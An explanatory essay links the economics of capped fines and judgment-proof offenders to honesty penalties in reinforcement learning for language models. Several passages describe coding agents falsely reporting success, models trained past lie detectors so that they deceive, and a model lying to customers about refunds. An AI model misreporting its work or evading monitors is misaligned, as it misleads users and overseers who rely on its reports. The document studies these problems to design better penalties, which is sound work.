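# Limited Liability and Capped Penalties: Deterring Offenders Who Cannot Pay and Penalizing Dishonesty in Reinforcement Learning

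## Fines, limited assets and penalties in training

Deterrence is the prevention of an act by the threat of a penalty. Economists who study law enforcement largely assume that a person compares what they would gain from an offence with what they would lose to the penalty, allowing for the chance of escaping it. The fine needed to deter an offence may therefore be more than the offender can pay. A similar problem arises in training language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train them partly by giving points for good answers, and some developers subtract points for dishonest ones. The training procedure can shrink or cap that subtraction before it affects the model.

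### Gains and expected fines

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set out the standard model in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. In this model, a person commits a harmful act when the gain from it exceeds the expected fine. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the detection probability *p*, the chance that the authorities catch and penalize a given offence.

Suppose a false tax return saves someone £1,000 and the tax office catches one false return in four. A fine of £3,000 then has an expected cost of £750, so cheating is still profitable. Raising the fine to £5,000 raises the expected cost to £1,250, which is more than the cheater gains. The deterrence condition is that the expected penalty must exceed the gain.

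This version of the model assumes that people are risk-neutral, so a one-in-four chance of losing £3,000 is as bad as a certain loss of £750. It also assumes that offenders keep their gain when caught, which fits some offences better than others. A tax office that catches a cheat, for example, normally collects the unpaid tax as well as the fine. A liar usually profits only if nobody notices, so "gain from lying" will mean how much more the liar gets from an undetected lie than from being honest.

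Detection is expensive, but a large fine can make up for a low probability of detection. This is why the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work became the starting point for the case for heavy, rarely imposed fines. However, an offender cannot pay more than they own. If the taxpayer in the example owns £2,000, the largest possible expected fine is £500, half the gain from cheating, even if the statute sets a higher fine.

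### Fines, liability and limited liability

A fine is a sum that the state sets and collects, whereas liability for accidents and broken contracts is an obligation to compensate someone for harm, so the size of the harm determines the sum. Polinsky and Shavell explain the choice between public and private enforcement by who has information about the offender. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it and can sue, but where victims cannot easily tell who injured them, there is a case for public investigators. A legislature can set a fine well above the harm to make up for the offenders who escape, while a court that awards ordinary damages starts from the victim's loss. Economists often don't keep the two separate. Polinsky and Shavell use "liability" for state sanctions too, and in their simplest case, where enforcement is certain, the best fine equals the harm.

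Both kinds of payment depend on the payer's means. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls parties "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full the amount for which a court has found them liable. He notes that a judgment can exceed the combined assets and liability insurance of a person or a firm. The law also sometimes protects part of a person's means. In the United States, according to the US Department of Labor, federal law limits how much of a worker's weekly earnings can be garnished, or deducted from wages to pay debts. The limit is the lesser of 25 per cent of disposable earnings and the amount by which those earnings exceed 30 times the federal minimum hourly wage, so nothing can be deducted from earnings below that threshold.

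A company's legal form also protects its owners' personal assets. Under the British rules in the government guide *Set up a private limited company*, a limited company is legally separate from its owners, who are responsible for its debts only up to the value of their financial investment. Suppose two friends put £10,000 into a company, and it holds £50,000 when a court orders it to pay £2 million for a chemical spill. The company owes the full £2 million, pays what it has and fails. The friends lose their investment but don't have to sell their houses to pay the rest.

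In the strict sense, then, limited liability protects owners. In a wider sense, the phrase covers any rule or fact that caps a party's losses, so the taxpayer with £2,000 has limited liability too.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and produces an answer by drawing from them. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The training program draws answers to a prompt and gives each one a reward, a number that may come from an automatic checker or from a second model trained on human preferences. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more likely. This adjustment is called the policy update, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing answers.

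*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the main policy optimization methods from one objective, the expected reward, which is the sum of the rewards for all possible answers, each weighted by the answer's probability. REINFORCE, the early method from which the others descend, changes the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. This works on average but is noisy, because a reward of 0.6 means little without the model's usual score for comparison. Later methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse than the baseline an answer did. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the change.

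PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the baseline with a second network. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without that network and compares answers to the same prompt with each other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the calculation. The program samples a group of *G* answers, often 8 or 16, and computes the mean and the standard deviation of their rewards. Each answer's advantage is

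advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, produces a group of four answers. It gets 1 point for reporting that it has finished the task and 0 for reporting that it has failed. A monitor subtracts 3 points for each report it finds false.

| What the agent does | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
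| Finishes the task and reports success | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Finishes the task and reports success | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Fails and admits it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and reports success; the monitor notices | 1 − 3 = −2 | −2 | −1.63 |

The mean reward is 0. The average squared deviation is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22, and dividing each deviation by it gives the last column. The update makes the true reports of success more likely and the false report less likely, while the honest admission contributes nothing to it.

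If the monitor misses the lie, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Every report of success, true or false, then has an advantage of 0.58, while the honest admission has an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the lie and pushes the model away from admitting failure.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives the mean-centred advantage in the third column.

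A theory of calculating offenders can apply to this process even though the model need not foresee a penalty or weigh anything up, because the comparison happens in the update, which on average favours whichever kind of answer scores higher. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well this simple comparison predicts the outcome of training. In one of their tasks, a small model judges whether a piece of code is correct. The verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward *b* and nobody checks it, so on faulty code it is a bluff that is always rewarded. The verdict "buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model supplies an input on which the code fails. Bottman and Oblomkov write *p* for the rate at which the model finds such inputs before training, which is unrelated to the detection probability.

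The honest verdict is then worth *pr* on average, and the bluff is worth *b*. In seven experimental conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run in which *pr* exceeded *b*. When *pr* was below *b*, honesty usually collapsed, though some runs escaped this because the model became better at finding valid evidence during training. Comparing *pr* with *b* is therefore a good first guide, at least for small models, but training changes the values being compared. These runs used the mean-centred advantage, and Bottman and Oblomkov report that dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold.

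### Honesty penalties

An honesty penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when a checker or monitor finds a false or deceptive statement. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activity and used it to help score pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1, so an undetected lie gained 1 point over the truth. If the detector catches a lie with probability *p*, a lie is worth 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*, on average, which is less than the 1 point for the truth when *p* is above one third.

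Cundy and Gleave converted those scores into simulated preferences, under which an undetected lie beat the truth about 73 per cent of the time. In the main version of the experiment, they trained a reward model on these preferences and used its outputs as the rewards for GRPO, so the update did not use the design's −1 directly. One also cannot treat *p* as fixed, because in some runs the trained models evaded the detector and deceived in over 85 per cent of their answers. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught a high enough share of lies, or when a separate term in the objective kept the model close enough to its starting point.

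A designer must also decide what the penalty applies to. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up label, in seven places, although in one of them it had added only the supporting import. The paper recommends scoring the report separately from the work. Overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports of the same work should earn the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. The comparison should include the over-hedged report because rewarding an agent merely for avoiding false claims encourages it to leave things out.

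### Lies and honest errors

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Everyday usage typically adds an intention to deceive. Under their definition, a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It would not be lying if it had come to believe the claim or had learned the words as a reflex.

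*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The testers ask a model a factual question in neutral terms and take its consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model under pressure to deceive and record what it states. They judge honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, so a model that believes the wrong date for a battle and states it is honest but inaccurate.

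*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar check to customer service. Before the conversation starts, the model must show it knows what the customer is entitled to, such as a refund. It then receives a business reason to deny the refund, but no instruction to lie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied to the most suspicious customers in 53 per cent of the scored cases, while GPT-5.5 lied in none. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference, since both models had passed the knowledge check.

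Such checks are hard to build into training. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Many experiments therefore penalize wrong answers, which are easier to check. *TruthRL* (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 0 for abstaining, such as by answering "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) treats this as one case of a general scheme with an adjustable penalty *λ* for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model has a chance *q* of being right, the expected reward for answering is *q* − *λ*(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* exceeds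 *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right if *λ* is 1, and more than 75 per cent if *λ* is 3.

Such a scheme penalizes a sincere mistake as heavily as a fabrication. This hardly affects whether a penalty survives the training procedure, because the update uses only the number, not the reason for it. But it matters a good deal for whether the penalty makes a model honest, since a model that has learned to abstain when unsure may still lie about a refund when it knows the answer.

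### Nominal and effective penalties

The nominal penalty is the one written in the law or the reward function. The effective penalty is the amount that reaches the offender's payoff or the model's training update. If a person who owns £2,000 is fined £20,000, the nominal penalty is £20,000 and the effective penalty is £2,000. A cap is an upper limit on the effective penalty, whatever the nominal penalty is. In this example, the cap is the person's wealth.

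Training can also cap penalties. Some systems clip rewards to a fixed range, so if the range is −1 to 1, a reward of −2 has the same effect as a reward of −200. Standard GRPO also limits penalties because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *TAP* (2026) proves that, as the penalty grows, the advantage of a single violation in a group of *G* answers levels off at −√(*G* − 1), or about −1.73 for four answers. Raising the coding agent's penalty from 3 points to 30 would therefore move its advantage only from −1.63 to −1.73.

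The penalty needed to deter an offence can be larger than any penalty that can take effect. If a taxpayer saves £1,000 by cheating and has a one in four chance of being caught, only a fine above £4,000 is an adequate deterrent, and a taxpayer who owns £2,000 cannot pay it. Similarly, if a lie gains a model 1 point and a monitor catches one lie in a hundred, the penalty must be roughly 100 points, but the reward range may stop at −1.

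## Working out how large a penalty must be

### From the gain to the penalty

If *g* is the gain from an offence and *f* the penalty, an offender can expect to end up with *g* − *pf*, so the deterrence condition is

*pf* > *g*, or equivalently *f* > *g*/*p*.

An authority that believes it catches twice as many offenders as it really does will therefore set a penalty half the necessary size.

When the state takes back an offender's gain, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, count that gain as part of the sanction. In the earlier tax example, the £4,000 needed for deterrence would then include the £1,000 of unpaid tax, so the fine on top would only need to exceed £3,000.

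The deterrence condition starts from the offender's gain, but much of the economics of law enforcement starts from the harm. Polinsky and Shavell divide the harm by the detection probability to get the best fine, a rule they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published in 1970) applies a similar rule to falsely labeled textiles. He adds the damage to buyers to the cost of enforcement and divides the sum by *p*. If the damage is $20,000 a year, enforcement costs $5,000 and the agency catches one seller in four, the penalty is $100,000.

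A seller who makes $30,000 a year from the labels would carry on, because the expected penalty is only $25,000. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, could accept that outcome because he weighs offenders' gains, as a benefit to society, against the harm. Stigler doubted that society places any value on the proceeds of most crimes. Someone who wants a language model not to lie at all needs to base the penalty on the gain from lying, however small the harm from a particular lie.

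### Becker's case for large, rare fines

The condition fixes only the product of *p* and *f*, so a government can reach the same expected fine with many combinations of the two. To choose among them, Becker adds up three losses to society from crime: the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the loss from punishing them.

Catching offenders is expensive. Public spending on police and courts in the United States was more than $3 billion in 1965, and averaged about $500 per reported offence for seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary. Prisons also use guards, buildings and the prisoners' own time. But a fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else, so Becker puts its social cost at "about zero", apart from the cost of collecting it.

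Risk-neutral offenders respond only to the expected fine, so halving *p* and doubling *f* reduces spending on detection without changing the number of offences or the damage they do. The same reasoning applies at the new values, so Becker concludes that society would lose least by bringing *p* arbitrarily close to zero and raising *f* to match.

Suppose 1,000 taxpayers could each save £1,000 by cheating, and each audit costs the tax office £100. If an audit always exposes a false return, the probability of detection is the share of returns that the office audits.

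| Share audited | Cost of audits | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | £50,000 | £2,000 |
| 1 in 4 | £25,000 | £4,000 |
| 1 in 20 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | £1,000 | £100,000 |

All four policies deter equally well, and the last costs a fiftieth as much as the first.

In Stigler's restatement, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine amounts to an expected punishment of $100. A larger fine would seem always to deter more, and seizing everything an offender owns may cost little more than collecting a moderate sum. But Stigler argued against uniformly severe punishments, because they give a minor offender no reason to stop short of a major offence.

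The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed up the extreme version in 1973 as "hang offenders with probability zero". Becker qualified the argument, which requires offenders who are indifferent to risk or dislike it. He read the evidence on serious crime as showing that offenders on balance like risk, in which case a smaller, more certain punishment can deter them better. Dhami and al-Nowaihi found that the case for severe, rare punishment still holds under two alternatives to standard theory in which people weight probabilities unevenly, but their model allows a fine of any size, even an infinite one.

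### Where wealth stops the argument

If an offender owns *W*, the fine that takes effect cannot exceed *W*. The expected fine is then at most *pW*, and deterrence requires

*p* > *g*/*W*.

The tax office can no longer keep reducing audits by raising the fine. If each taxpayer owns £20,000, it must audit more than one return in 20. If each owns £2,000, it must audit more than half, at a cost of over £50,000, and announcing a fine of £100,000 would not reduce the number of audits needed. Fines cannot deter someone who owns less than the gain, because even if they were certain to be caught, they would lose less than they made.

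These figures assume that the offender cannot use the gain to pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell make the same assumption for simplicity, and it fits gains like the pleasure of eating a meal stolen from a cabin. If the gain is money that the state can find, the offender can be fined more. A taxpayer with £2,000 who has saved another £1,000 by cheating can lose £3,000, so the tax office needs to audit just over a third of returns.

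Becker's logic still applies up to the ceiling. Polinsky and Shavell show that if offenders are risk-neutral and the fine is below their wealth, the state can raise the fine and spend less on detection without changing deterrence. The optimal policy therefore sets the fine equal to the offender's entire wealth. It also tolerates some offences whose harm exceeds the offender's gain. If the expected fine equalled the harm, reducing detection slightly would lead a few more people to offend, but their gains would nearly match the harm they did. The state would save money on detection with almost no net harm to society.

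Polinsky and Shavell credited Becker in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (1984) with proving that the best fine is the offender's whole wealth, but wrote in their 2005 survey that he did not formally consider limits on fines. Becker's text supports the later account. His passage on lowering *p* towards zero sets no ceiling on *f*. He discusses offenders' limited means separately, when he compares fines with prison, and accepts there that fines alone are not enough if the harm exceeds what offenders own. He cites a study in which about half of the people convicted of minor crimes could not pay their fines.

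### A coding agent that has failed its tests

The same calculation gives the penalty for a lie in training. Suppose the coding agent's program has failed its tests. As before, an honest report of failure earns 0 and a false report of success earns 1, or 1 − *f* if the monitor catches it. The expected reward for lying is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p*(1 − *f*) = 1 − *pf*.

The gain from lying is 1, so the condition is *pf* > 1. With *p* = 0.2, the penalty must exceed 5. At a penalty of 3, lying has an expected reward of 0.4, which is still better than honesty. At a penalty of 6, the expected reward is −0.2. If the monitor actually catches only one lie in ten, the penalty must exceed 10.

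The penalty needed depends on how the designer writes the reward. Some would give a caught lie −*f* instead of 1 − *f*, which cancels the point for success as well as imposing a penalty. The written penalty then has to exceed only 4, because the lie also loses that point. In both versions a caught lie loses more than 5 points in total, just as the tax cheat loses the same amount whether or not the law calls the repaid tax a fine.

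Repetition doesn't relax the condition if the penalty applies separately to each lie the monitor catches. Ten undetected lies earn ten points, and the expected gain and expected penalty both grow tenfold. This holds even though repetition raises the chance of catching someone at least once, which Stigler gives as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* offences. For ten lies and *p* = 0.2, that chance is 89 per cent.

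Risk-neutrality is a safer assumption in reinforcement learning than it is for people. In REINFORCE, the average update is proportional to the reward, so a one-in-five chance of losing 6 points has the same average effect as a guaranteed loss of 1.2 points. Methods that rescale rewards within each group of answers break this equivalence.

### Answers that may be wrong

When a checker penalizes wrong answers instead of lies, the uncertainty is about whether the answer is right. Under the scheme already described, with a penalty of *λ* for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if its chance *q* of being right exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). This is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between recognition errors and declining to decide. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the cutoff Chow's threshold in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

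The deterrence condition, *pf* > *g*, also determines when guessing scores worse on average than abstaining. A right guess scores 1 more than abstaining, so *g* = 1. A wrong guess scores −*λ*, which is 1 + *λ* less than a right one, so the full penalty is *f* = 1 + *λ*. The checker penalizes every wrong answer, so *p* = 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the guess is right. The condition becomes (1 − *q*)(1 + *λ*) > 1, which simplifies to *q* < *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The coding agent's break-even penalty of 5 corresponds to *λ* = 4, which discourages guesses that are less than 80 per cent likely to be right.

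The next table gives the threshold for three penalties and the expected reward for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty *λ* | Threshold | 60% confident | 85% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −1.20 | 0.175 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 91% | −3.40 | −0.65 | 0.45 |

At *λ* = 10, a model that is 85 per cent confident should abstain, even though it would usually be right. Raising the confidence threshold closer to 100 per cent requires a much larger penalty. For example, a threshold of 99 per cent requires *λ* = 99.

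A designer can also choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The penalty is then 1 point for a target of 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (For 75 per cent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some examinations have long used penalties of this kind, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used language model tests that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

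The formula leaves the choice of threshold open. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from a mistake, but calls this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. Training with a single value of *λ* therefore applies the same risk tolerance to every user. Stating the threshold in the prompt avoids this if the model can learn to respond to it. An early attempt at such training failed to produce different behaviour for different thresholds, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* presents a method that does let models use the stated threshold to decide whether to answer.

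### Training that stays near a reference model

The deterrence condition identifies the better-paid answer, but not how often a trained model will give it. That depends partly on a second term in many training objectives, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually the version from which training began. The term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, multiplied by a weight *β*. For a given prompt, training then maximizes

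expected reward − *β* × KL divergence from the reference model.

One can solve this exactly if the model is free to choose any probabilities that sum to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Let π(*y*) be the trained model's probability of answer *y*, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) the reference model's and *r*(*y*) the expected reward. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

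*r*(*y*) − *β*[log π(*y*) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + 1] + *c* = 0,

where *c* is the same for every answer and ensures that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives the form that appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

log π(*y*) = log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/*β* + constant.

Now write this line once for the lie and once for the honest report, and subtract. The constant disappears, leaving

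log-odds of lying = reference log-odds + (expected reward for lying − expected reward for honesty)/*β*.

The odds of lying are the probability of lying divided by the probability of honesty, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Even odds have log-odds of zero. For the coding agent, the shift in log-odds is (1 − *pf*)/*β*.

The formula describes a balance between the push from the reward and the pull from the KL term. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a checker that makes mistakes. It sorts answers into good and bad and works out how strongly the KL term pulls the log-odds between them back toward their reference value. The pull is *β* times the distance from that value. The model settles where this pull offsets the reward's push.

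Che and colleagues give a typical range for *β* of 0.001 to 0.05. The table below compares the top of that range, 0.05, with 0.5 for a coding agent that initially lies half the time, with *p* fixed at 0.2.

| Penalty *f* | Expected reward for lying | Lying rate if *β* = 0.05 | Lying rate if *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 99.97% | 69% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | −0.2 | 1.8% | 40% |
| 10 | −1 | about 2 in a billion | 12% |

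At the break-even penalty of 5, training does not change the lying rate. Above 5, the rate falls, and it falls faster when *β* is smaller. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty for any target rate. Reducing lying from half of all reports to one in a thousand means lowering the log-odds by 6.9, which requires a penalty of about 6.7 if *β* is 0.05 and about 22 if it is 0.5.

The result also depends on how often the reference model lies. If it lies in 99.9 per cent of such cases, a penalty of 6 with *β* = 0.05 meets the deterrence condition but still leaves the trained model lying about 95 per cent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. As *β* approaches zero, the trained model concentrates on the highest-reward answer that the reference model can produce, and the result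 depends only on which answer has the higher reward.

A bounded reward gap therefore produces a bounded shift. If penalties are capped at 10, the coding agent's expected reward for lying cannot fall below −1, and training can divide the odds of lying by at most e<sup>1/*β*</sup>, which is about 7 when *β* is 0.5 and nearly 500 million when it is 0.05. For the usual values of *β*, a cap somewhat above the break-even penalty does little harm. A cap below it is much worse, because lying then has a higher expected reward than honesty, and a small *β* magnifies the effect of that difference. With a cap of 3, the agent almost always lies after training.

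Che and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Chow's rule, which is that training shifts the log-odds of answering by the expected gain from answering divided by *β*. Their proof assumes that training can adjust each prompt's log-odds separately. A real model uses the same parameters for many prompts, so penalties for wrong answers to hard questions can also change how it responds to easy ones. In their experiments, small language models trained under such a rule stopped answering questions they could still answer correctly.

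## When the offender cannot pay: the judgment-proof problem

Tax cheats break the law on purpose, but many people and firms that owe more than they can pay caused harm by accident, for example by driving too fast, skipping an inspection or running a dangerous plant. Liability gives them a reason to take care and to avoid activities that are not worth the risk. Shavell used a model of accidents to show how limited assets weaken both incentives.

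### Care under two liability rules

The model concerns an injurer, someone whose activity may harm others. The injurer chooses a level of care *x*, measured by the dollar value they place on the effort. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), though each extra dollar of care lowers it by less than the one before. Injurers who cause accidents are always identified in the model, so *p* is not a probability of detection. An accident causes a loss *L*, which exceeds the injurer's assets *y*.

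Society bears both the cost of care and the cost of accidents, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* in total. That sum is lowest where the last dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected losses, or

−*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1,

where *p*′(*x*) is the rate at which the probability changes with care. Shavell calls this level of care efficient.

Under strict liability, injurers must pay for every accident they cause, however careful they were. But their assets cap the effective penalty at *y*, so someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. A risk-neutral injurer therefore minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and stops adding care where −*p*′(*x*)*y* = 1. Since *y* is smaller than *L*, they take too little care. If *y* is so small that even the first dollar of care would save them less than a dollar, they take none. Above that point, care rises with assets. These two results are the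 first half of Shavell's Proposition 1.

A negligence rule makes injurers pay only if they took less than due care, which Shavell sets at the efficient level. Taking due care then frees them from liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. This difference implies the second half of the proposition, that negligence leads some injurers to take efficient care even though they own less than the loss they might cause and would take too little care under strict liability.

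Suppose a precaution costs $3,000 and cuts the risk of a $100,000 loss from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. It is worth taking because it saves $5,000 in expected losses. Under strict liability, it saves the injurer 5 per cent of their assets, *y*, which exceeds $3,000 only if they own more than $60,000. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution saves them 10 per cent of *y*, which exceeds $3,000 once they own more than $30,000.

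| Assets | Expected cost without care | With care, strict liability | With care, negligence | Does the injurer take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Under neither rule |
| $40,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | Only under negligence |
| $80,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | Under both rules |

The precaution in this example is all or nothing. If injurers can instead spend any amount on care, and every $3,000 halves the risk, the efficient amount is about $3,600. Under strict liability, injurers with less than about $43,000 in assets spend nothing on care, those with $60,000 spend about $1,400, and those with $80,000 spend about $2,700. Under negligence, injurers with less than about $36,000 spend nothing, and those with more spend the full $3,600.

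Negligence also has a weakness, because careful injurers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause. In the all-or-nothing example, someone who gains $4,000 from the activity will spend $3,000 on care and go ahead, although the remaining risk costs other people $5,000. Under strict liability, a person with ample assets would stay out, but someone with $20,000 would go ahead without taking care, since their expected payment is only $2,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it stands to lose only $100 million.

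He also assumes that care takes effort, not money. If the injurer has to spend $3,000 on the precaution, a victim can no longer claim that money, and the threshold under strict liability falls slightly, to $57,000. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) cites a 1990 result by Beard that firms may even take too much care, because victims in effect subsidize their spending on safety. Limited assets therefore usually, but not always, reduce care.

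### Why injurers with few assets buy little insurance

The people least able to pay for an accident also have the least reason to buy liability insurance, even though an insurer could pay what they can't. For someone with $30,000 who faces a 10 per cent chance of owing $100,000, full cover costs $10,000 at a fair price, meaning a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. Without insurance, their expected loss is only $3,000. The other $7,000 of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on victims.

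A risk-neutral person in this position buys no liability insurance. A risk-averse person may be willing to pay extra for security, but Shavell shows that below some level of assets they also go without. Above that level, if insurers can observe care, the premium falls as care rises, and the injurer buys full cover and takes efficient care. If insurers can't observe care, the injurer buys partial cover and generally does not take efficient care, because the insurer bears much of the loss.

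Under the negligence rule, nobody in the model buys insurance, because people can avoid liability more cheaply by being careful. This result assumes that courts judge care without error. Shavell notes that risk-averse injurers might insure if they were unsure how a court would rule.

### How firms put assets out of reach

Shavell takes the injurer's assets as given, but a firm can arrange to have few. Che and Spier describe the New York taxi trade, where accidents involving taxis and livery cars rose by 41 per cent in the 1990s. Most of the city's 12,000 taxis carried minimal insurance. An owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, the licence to operate a cab, worth about $275,000. Many owners had borrowed so heavily against their medallions that victims who won in court could seize little. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each, so a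 victim could reach only the assets of one small company.

Che and Spier use an example to show how borrowing can leave less money for accident victims. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 from the business. The business has a one-in-ten chance of an accident that causes $1,000 of harm. If the debt is senior, meaning that the lender has first claim on the assets, an accident leaves the lender with the $300 medallion and the victims with $200. If the victims came first, they would get all $500. Senior debt therefore costs the victims $30 on average, and the entrepreneur gains the same amount through cheaper credit.

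This doesn't mean society should forbid senior debt. A lender who might lose the medallion would charge about 11 per cent interest, which would leave the entrepreneur with only $167 to lose in an accident instead of $200. Suppose an $18 effort would cut the risk of an accident from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. With $200 at stake, the effort saves $20 on average and is worth making, but with $167 at stake it saves only $16.70. So for a fixed amount of borrowing, the entrepreneur takes more care if the debt is senior. But the entrepreneur chooses how much to borrow, and can borrow another $200 against the future earnings and spend it at once, leaving the company with nothing for victims to claim and the entrepreneur with no financial reason to be careful.

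A large company can also leave dangerous work to a small one. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before tankers carried it to American refineries. Che and Spier report that Ringleb and Wiggins, in 1990, attributed a 20 per cent increase in the number of small US corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large firms outsourcing risky activities. Later evidence is mixed, and one study found that the oil industry had on the whole brought more operations in-house as liability increased. Ringleb and Wiggins also relied on comparisons between industries, which may differ in ways unrelated to liability.

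### Inability to pay and escape from detection

An injurer who can't pay in full may face the same expected penalty as one who often escapes detection. Suppose a company owns $1 million and its victims can identify it after 30 per cent of its accidents. If an accident causes $100,000 of harm, the company expects to pay $30,000. A person who owns only $30,000 and is always identified expects to pay the same amount. A court can correct the company's incentives by raising the award to about $333,000, which the company can pay. Neither a higher award nor better detection would change the person's incentives, because the person is already certain to lose everything they own.

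J. S. Summers's 1983 article *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* is about defendants with limited assets, though its title can suggest defendants who escape. Shavell credits it with an earlier analysis of why negligence gives stronger incentives than strict liability when assets are limited. Some defendants both disappear and leave nothing to collect. For example, a small firm that expects a claim may pay out its money to its owners and dissolve, so that the victims know who harmed them but recover nothing.

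### Texas oil producers and compulsory bonds

Small oil firms are a good test of the theory because a leaking well can cost far more to clean up than its owner is worth. Boomhower's 2015 thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed for breaches of oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had gone out of business and had no assets.

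Texas then made it harder to avoid such costs. A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond, usually an insurer's promise to pay the state for environmental damage that a bankrupt producer leaves behind. Most producers had previously been able to pay a $100 annual fee instead. The bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for larger operations, though producers could choose a bond of $2 per foot of well depth instead. Insurers typically charged between 1 and 2.5 per cent of the bond each year, but could charge more than 10 or 15 per cent if a firm had weak finances or a poor safety record. They had reason to consider a producer's finances as well as its safety record because they could seek repayment from the producer.

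In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects by comparing firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered, and firms could not change it.

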